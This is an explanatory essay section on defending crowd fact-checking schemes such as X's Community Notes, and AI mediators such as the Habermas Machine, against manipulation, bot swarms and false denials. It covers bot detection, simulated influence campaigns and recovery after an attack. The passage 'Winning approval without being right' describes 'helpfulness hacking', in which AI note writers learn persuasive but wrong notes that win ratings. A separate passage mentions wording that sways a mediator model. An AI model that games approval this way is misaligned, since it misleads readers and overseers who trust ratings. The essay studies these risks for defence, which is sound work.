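"Accuracy" here means closeness to the scores that the program would eventually reach with many ratings, because nobody had independently checked the notes. An insider with years of good ratings would gain more influence under this system, and so could do more damage if they started to lie.

### AI note writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting both people and models write notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in the scheme comes from who rates the notes, not who writes them. X opened a public interface for AI writers in September 2025. A year later, X was displaying 86% more notes each day.

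In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote about half of those on display. Miller and colleagues report that it used only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it avoids posts unlikely to get a successful note. Once one of its notes has three ratings, a program also checks every minute whether the note could still succeed and deletes it if not. This saves volunteers' time, but a few hostile early ratings could remove a correct note before most raters see it. The program takes raters' viewpoints into account, which should help when all the hostile ratings come from one side.

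In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok 4 Fast to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to write. They used ratings from 42,521 people to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts. Raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones, while raters on the right scored them only about 1 point higher.

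A smaller share of AI notes than human notes appeared, 13% compared with 18%. AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average, 0.21 compared with 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

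The growth of AI writing has also concentrated influence over Community Notes. Indicator objects that a project meant to involve ordinary users now depends on "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Keith Coleman, who runs the project, replied that people clearly value the notes AI writes.

### Winning approval without being right

Raters' approval is only indirect evidence that a note is true. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which models trained to get high ratings learn to write neutral-sounding, persuasive notes that may be wrong.

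A made-up example shows how this could look like progress. An AI writer drafts 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 15% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones, so 140 appear and 5 (3.6%) are wrong. Training then makes all the notes so convincing that raters approve 30% of both kinds. Now 300 appear and 30 (10%) are wrong. The approval rate has more than doubled, but the share of published notes that are wrong has nearly tripled.

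X's system gives AI writers a strong incentive to seek raters' approval. A writer with a 10% success rate (approved notes minus rejected ones) may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer also uses past ratings to choose posts, write notes and screen drafts. Each of these steps may favour accurate notes, because raters often do, but will also favour a falsehood that appeals to both camps.

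Li and Bakker's results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language, but those who criticized a note marked it "incorrect" about equally often whether it was written by AI (24.0%) or by a human (22.6%). The AI notes did cite news sites with somewhat better reputations, according to ratings independent of Community Notes.

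More ratings of the same kind cannot settle the question. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which studies notes that a model revises after people comment, again uses the scheme's helpfulness score as a key measure. The direct remedy is for experts to check a random sample of published notes without knowing their authors or ratings. X could then base AI writers' quotas partly on the error rate.

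Li and colleagues also suggest helping raters look past good writing. Two AI systems could debate a note before a person rates it, with one attacking its sources and the other defending them. This might expose a certificate from the wrong town, but both systems could miss the same mistake if they learned from similar text.

### Models that summarise a group's opinion

In Community Notes, a model writes notes and people decide which ones are shown. A model that acts as a mediator has more power, because it summarizes for the group what its members think. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. Participants then criticize a leading draft, and the system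 revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to statements written by people, and that the machine included dissenting voices instead of simply siding with the majority. This is good evidence that a model can draft a statement people like, but the second model again selects for endorsement, so nothing in the process checks whether the statement is true.

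*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" the machine looks for consists of claims people accept for the purpose of a conversation, whether or not they believe them. A statement of these claims is useful for deciding what to do next, but it becomes misleading if a newspaper reports it as what residents believe.

The mediator is also a single point of failure, because its bias affects everything the group reads about itself, while a biased rater casts only one vote among many. Suppose 100 residents discuss the water. Seventy trust the tests, 20 want more samples from one old pumping station, and 10 trust nothing the company publishes. The model writes, "Residents trust the tests but value transparency." The 20 can see that their request is missing, but each may think that nobody else made it. An attacker who controls the model, or who finds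 wording that sways it, could produce the same result without adding any fake residents.

Ordinary participants can exploit a mediator too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the Habermas Machine is vulnerable to people who misstate their opinions and to coordinated groups, and suggests that extreme opinions might have more influence than moderate ones. Letting participants criticize drafts may offset some of this. The group can also protect itself by publishing all the original opinions, having models from different developers summarize them separately, and counting how many people support each specific request. Then someone could notice that 20 people asked for the same samples.

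Some critics object even to an honest mediator. Volpe, for example, argues that designing a system to produce consensus conflicts with the purpose of deliberation. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, on Volpe's reading, did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A mediator that also reported the remaining disagreements would partly address this objection.

### Correct views that only a minority holds

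Bridging has a similar weakness, because a camp can block a true note by rating it low. Suppose the left gives a correct note an average rating of 1.0 and the right gives it 0.2. Under the model in the earlier example, the note's own term would be 0.3, so it would stay hidden however good its evidence was. Critics can fairly say that this protects the falsehoods that matter most to one camp, since its members will reject corrections to them.

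Defenders can reply that hiding a note only leaves the post uncorrected. It does not mark the post as true, and contributors can still read and improve the note. This reply is reasonable when other corrections are available, but weaker on platforms that have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes, as Meta has in the United States, because readers there may see no correction at all.

Another reply is that letting one camp publish notes on its own would give the opposing camp the same power. Readers would see more true notes that one side rejects, but also more false notes that serve one side. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate each camp is, which we can't learn from ratings.

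The objection also applies to rules other than bridging. Ten reports of 100 have little effect on the median, whether they come from liars or from chemists who measured 100. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat these cases alike, and any rule that protects a group from small minorities will sometimes overrule one that is right. Members therefore need a way to present evidence that counts regardless of how many people support it. In the water example, the group could agree in advance that an accredited laboratory's test decides whether lead exceeds the limit, and use bridging only to choose which accurate note best explains the result.

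## Testing the defences and limiting the damage

If a group lets an accredited laboratory settle questions about lead, it has some claims whose truth doesn't depend on its raters. It can use those claims to test its defences before an attacker does. The test should also cover the effect on honest members, because a defence that stops fake accounts can silence genuine volunteers or hide true claims.

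### A test procedure

1. Fix the claims to protect. The tester can reuse the claims with known answers from the earlier tests of accuracy and persuasion, add some obscure local ones, and hide part of the set from the people who build the defences. The tester also decides in advance what counts as failure, such as publishing a false note, hiding a true one or delaying it until most readers have seen the post.
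2. Record the results without an attack, first with the defences off and then with them on. The difference is what the defences cost the group on an ordinary day.
3. Attack the same claims with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 false accounts, again with the defences off and on. Some attackers should know how the defences work and have time to adapt, as a real adversary would.
4. Stop the attack and keep measuring for several weeks.

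The tester can replay old ratings with false ones added, or run a copy of the scheme with volunteers. A secret test on the live scheme would deceive people, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Error | False claims accepted and true claims rejected, as separate figures | Reporting only overall accuracy |
| Time to detection | Hours from the first hostile action to the first correct alarm | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
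| Harmless participants blocked | Genuine members who lost their account or their vote, and for how long | Counting only permanent bans |
| Error remaining | Wrong beliefs, notes and stored records weeks after the attack | Stopping when the fake accounts are gone |

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a defence works. If it withstands 100 out of 100 simulated attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

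### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly genuine accounts, as in the earlier example of bans. If 1% of a scheme's 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts will flag 95 fakes and 198 genuine accounts. About two thirds of the flagged accounts would then be genuine.

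The same detector does much better when an attack is concentrated on one note. If 101 honest raters and 20 fake ones rate a note, it flags about 19 fake accounts and 2 honest ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. By the earlier jury calculation, ignoring those 21 ratings would raise the majority's accuracy from 51% to about 97%. The scheme could therefore reasonably discount flagged ratings on a note under attack, but it should not ban people site-wide on the same evidence.

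The total number of flags can also reveal an attack before anyone knows which accounts are behind it. With no fake accounts, the detector would flag about 200 of the 10,000, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 30, so a count of 293 is a strong warning. This inference depends on a stable false-alarm rate, which may rise when a local news story brings in hundreds of residents at once.

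A second detector of the same quality would reduce the 198 wrongly flagged accounts to about 4 and still catch 90 of the fake ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's.

### Simulating a whole campaign

Defenders can rarely observe how a swarm makes decisions, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study its behaviour and test detectors against it. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such simulation covered here. Language models play "civilians", who form the audience on an imitation social network, and "operators", who run the campaign's accounts. A hidden manager program guides the operators through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading messages and adapting them. Each run has a matching run with the same civilians but no operators or manager.

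Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encounters a post, another model judges what the post implies about that attitude and how persuasive it is. A fixed formula then changes the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence.

Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns, with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. One campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points more than in the matching runs. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. They also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that it works at that size.

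Olejnik and colleagues state that these figures don't estimate how far real people would move. The researchers assumed that a persuasive post from a trusted source changes the reader's attitude, and they set the update rate themselves. Halving that rate would halve the effect of each post without any change to the campaign. All three results are statistically clear, but only in the sense that they recur across simulated runs. The matching runs also contain 1,000 fewer accounts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of more accounts posting about the subject. Models also play every part, and they tend to conform to their peers more readily than people do.

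The system is more useful for finding where a defence works or fails. It records each step from publishing a post to a change in someone's score, so a tester could see whether a defence reduced the number of hostile posts, the number of people who saw them or the effect on those who did. Counting exposures alone would be misleading. The campaign against public institutions produced only about a fifth more recorded exposures than the other campaign, but 90% of its exposures changed a score, compared with roughly 30% of the other's. Olejnik and colleagues have not yet tested any defences, but they list moderation and counter-campaigns as future work.

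A much smaller simulation, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), has 10 attackers and 40 ordinary agents. It varies how much the attackers know about their teammates and whether they discuss strategy, but repeats each setting only three times, too few to reveal an occasional failure. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues want future simulations to compare centrally run accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams of people and AI. They also want researchers to evaluate detectors separately in each language and dialect, since a detector that works well in English may not work as well in others.

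### Genuine people accused of being bots

A scheme might ask members to report suspected bots to improve its detector. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023), the first large-scale study of bot accusations on Twitter, found that people mostly used the word "bot" to deny that an opponent was human. A detector trained on such reports could learn to recognise unpopular opinions.

Automatic detectors can also treat some groups worse than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Among posts cut to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. They could not confirm who was autistic or rule out that some posts were AI-generated, and newer detectors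 may behave differently. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. A tester should therefore report false alarms for each group the defence might affect, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group.

A volunteer whom the scheme wrongly labels as AI may lose readers' trust, even if their note is accurate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped produce it.

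### True evidence dismissed as fake

Suppose a resident photographs a genuine laboratory certificate showing too much lead in the water, and the water company replies that the picture is AI-generated. If people believe the company, or give it the benefit of the doubt, it gains what researchers call the liar's dividend. This excuse may sound more plausible as more people learn that fakes can be convincing.

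Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories fake. In five experiments with over 15,000 American adults, participants learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story fake. Some replies stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents. Both kinds increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than an apology or silence. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one study, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read the false denial.

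The denials mostly failed when participants had watched a video of the scandal, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. Their effect on belief in the scandal was inconsistent, so some people may have supported the politician without thinking the story was false.

A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Those who then read that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. Some of that gap is probably due to the apology itself lowering the rating, since it amounted to admitting to being drunk at work. In the researchers' analysis, the belief that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only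 about a sixth of the effect. The participants were mostly students and took part in early 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for other groups, and may have changed as fake videos have improved.

Knowing the speaker or the subject may help people reject a false denial. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied a tweet that dismissed an authentic recording from Sudan as AI-generated. Most commenters in the sample disagreed with the tweet, pointing to inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not imitate. This reasoning will become less reliable as AI improves, but checking the lead certificate with the laboratory will work however good forgeries become.

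### Side effects of labels and warnings

Labels can mislead people about content that doesn't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found people consider unlabelled posts more credible when other posts carry a warning, even after someone explains how the labelling works. In a survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI ones.

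*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels saying only that AI made a post had little effect on whether people meant to share it, but labels warning that the content might mislead were better at discouraging them. For the note scheme, "This certificate is from another town" would therefore be more useful than "AI-generated".

General warnings about fakes seem to have milder side effects than one might fear. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues invited readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to take one of two quizzes. One was about spotting AI-generated pictures, which readers did correctly only 28% of the time, and the other was about current affairs. Among the 17,199 people who took part, those who got the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and trusted all the news outlets slightly less, including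 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. But they visited its website about 2.5% more often over the next few days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions after five months. Almost all the participants were subscribers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have no news source they trust.

### Private groups and the power of those who check

People who can no longer tell who is real may move to private groups. Schroeder and colleagues say these groups can be safer and have clearer rules, but their members meet fewer people who disagree with them. Private moderators also gain power that outsiders can't easily inspect. On public platforms, readers and ranking programs may respond to floods of AI posts by favouring accounts with many followers or official badges. That would keep out many fake accounts, but ordinary residents would also lose influence to celebrities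 and politicians.

Whoever runs the checks can misuse them. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that authoritarian governments have adopted the language of fact-checking for propaganda. During Uganda's 2021 election, the government blocked social media after a platform removed accounts linked to the government. Removing fake accounts can therefore lead a government to cut everyone off from social media, even when the removal is justified.

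Official AI agents that reply to false claims carry similar risks. Schroeder and colleagues call them perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure they discuss, because a government could use them to drown out its critics. The researchers would allow such agents only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and only where someone has verified that manipulation is happening.

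### Recovering from an attack

The scheme should first show readers which claims are still unconfirmed. If the ratings on the water note look suspicious, it can display "Unconfirmed: we have asked the laboratory about this certificate" during the check. Marchal and colleagues propose visual markers for different levels of certainty, so that a claim based on scientific consensus looks different from one assembled from blogs. The scheme should give every claim a status, including "nobody has checked this", because readers might assume that an unmarked claim is confirmed. It should also set a deadline for each "unconfirmed" status, because otherwise an attacker could use a few suspicious ratings to cast permanent doubt on a true note.

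If the claim proves false, the scheme has to withdraw everything that depends on it. For the false lead figure, that might include three later notes, an encyclopedia article and an AI writer's stored records.

1. The scheme marks the original claim as withdrawn and gives the reason, but keeps the text available so that people can see what changed.
2. It follows the citations forward and rechecks each item without the false figure. One of the three notes may also cite a genuine test and can stay.
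3. It notifies the encyclopedia and, where possible, the people who saw the original note.
4. It corrects the AI writer's records and tests the writer's decisions as well as its answers, since a model can state a corrected fact and still act on the old one.

Marchal and colleagues want evaluators to test whether AI agents that learn a new fact can reconsider related information they have stored, without being prompted. An agent that learns there is a new pope, for example, should also reconsider what it has stored about the Catholic Church's views. They also call for public logs of retracted outputs and important model updates.

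A correction may not undo all the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week anyway. If the false note blamed a named engineer, the scheme should explicitly clear the engineer and measure opinions of the engineer separately from beliefs about the water.

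Honest members also need a way to get their accounts and votes back. If the scheme blocks all 293 accounts in the earlier example and each one appeals, reviewing them at ten minutes each will take about 49 hours. If the scheme has already decided the note, restoring a member's vote does them little good unless the scheme also recounts the ratings. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with mistakes. Telling the account holder first would be safer, because a public announcement would spread the accusation before anyone had checked it.

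The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to let users complain free of charge. Platforms may not leave decisions on those complaints to automated systems alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules, so a scheme run by volunteers might have to set up its own appeals process.

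Finally, the scheme should publish an incident report that gives the false claim, the dates, the estimated number of accounts and the results for all four measures in the test procedure. Including the number of honest people the scheme blocked would let outsiders judge the defence as well as the attack. The report can leave out the detector's exact thresholds, since attackers would stay just below them.

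### Who should oversee the defences

A platform that investigates itself has reasons to report few attacks and mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions. It would set common standards of evidence, combine platform data with the work of journalists and whistleblowers, and publish verified incident reports that regulators could act on. The observatory could not punish anyone and would depend on platforms for much of its data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the African Union could run regional early-warning networks, as they already do for election observation. This could work well against foreign campaigns, but member governments may be reluctant to investigate each other.

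Warnings on the user's screen leave more of the decision to the user. Schroeder and colleagues' optional "AI shields" could score posts on the user's device, which would keep reading habits private. But people may notice a warning and still be influenced. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Labels disclosing this slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. Labels on suspected swarms might work differently, so a platform should measure what users believe and do after seeing them, as well as whether they trust the post.

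Mandatory audits would put the burden on platforms instead. To enforce them, Schroeder and colleagues suggest requiring audited figures on bot traffic and barring platforms that refuse to comply from app stores or advertising markets. Platforms would find the threat hard to ignore, but it would give app-store owners more power and could shut out small or decentralised networks that can't afford an audit. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections and public debate and to pay for a yearly independent audit. An audit of paperwork could still approve a detector that nobody has tried to fool, so auditors should also run simulated attacks. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a survey of laws on misinformation, notes that these laws do not typically address the erosion of faith in truth itself, the harm behind the liar's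 dividend.

Marchal and colleagues propose protecting some reliable knowledge in "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked. Groups of libraries, universities and museums would maintain them, and both people and AI models could use them to check claims. A sanctuary could hold the legal limit for lead and the laboratory's past certificates, but it would be little help with an accusation that first appeared this morning. Its curators would also decide whose knowledge deserves protection. Marchal and colleagues want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge, and they acknowledge that efforts to uphold standards can become paternalistic. A sanctuary would therefore need its own appeals process, so that a resident could challenge the curators' omission of a genuine certificate.
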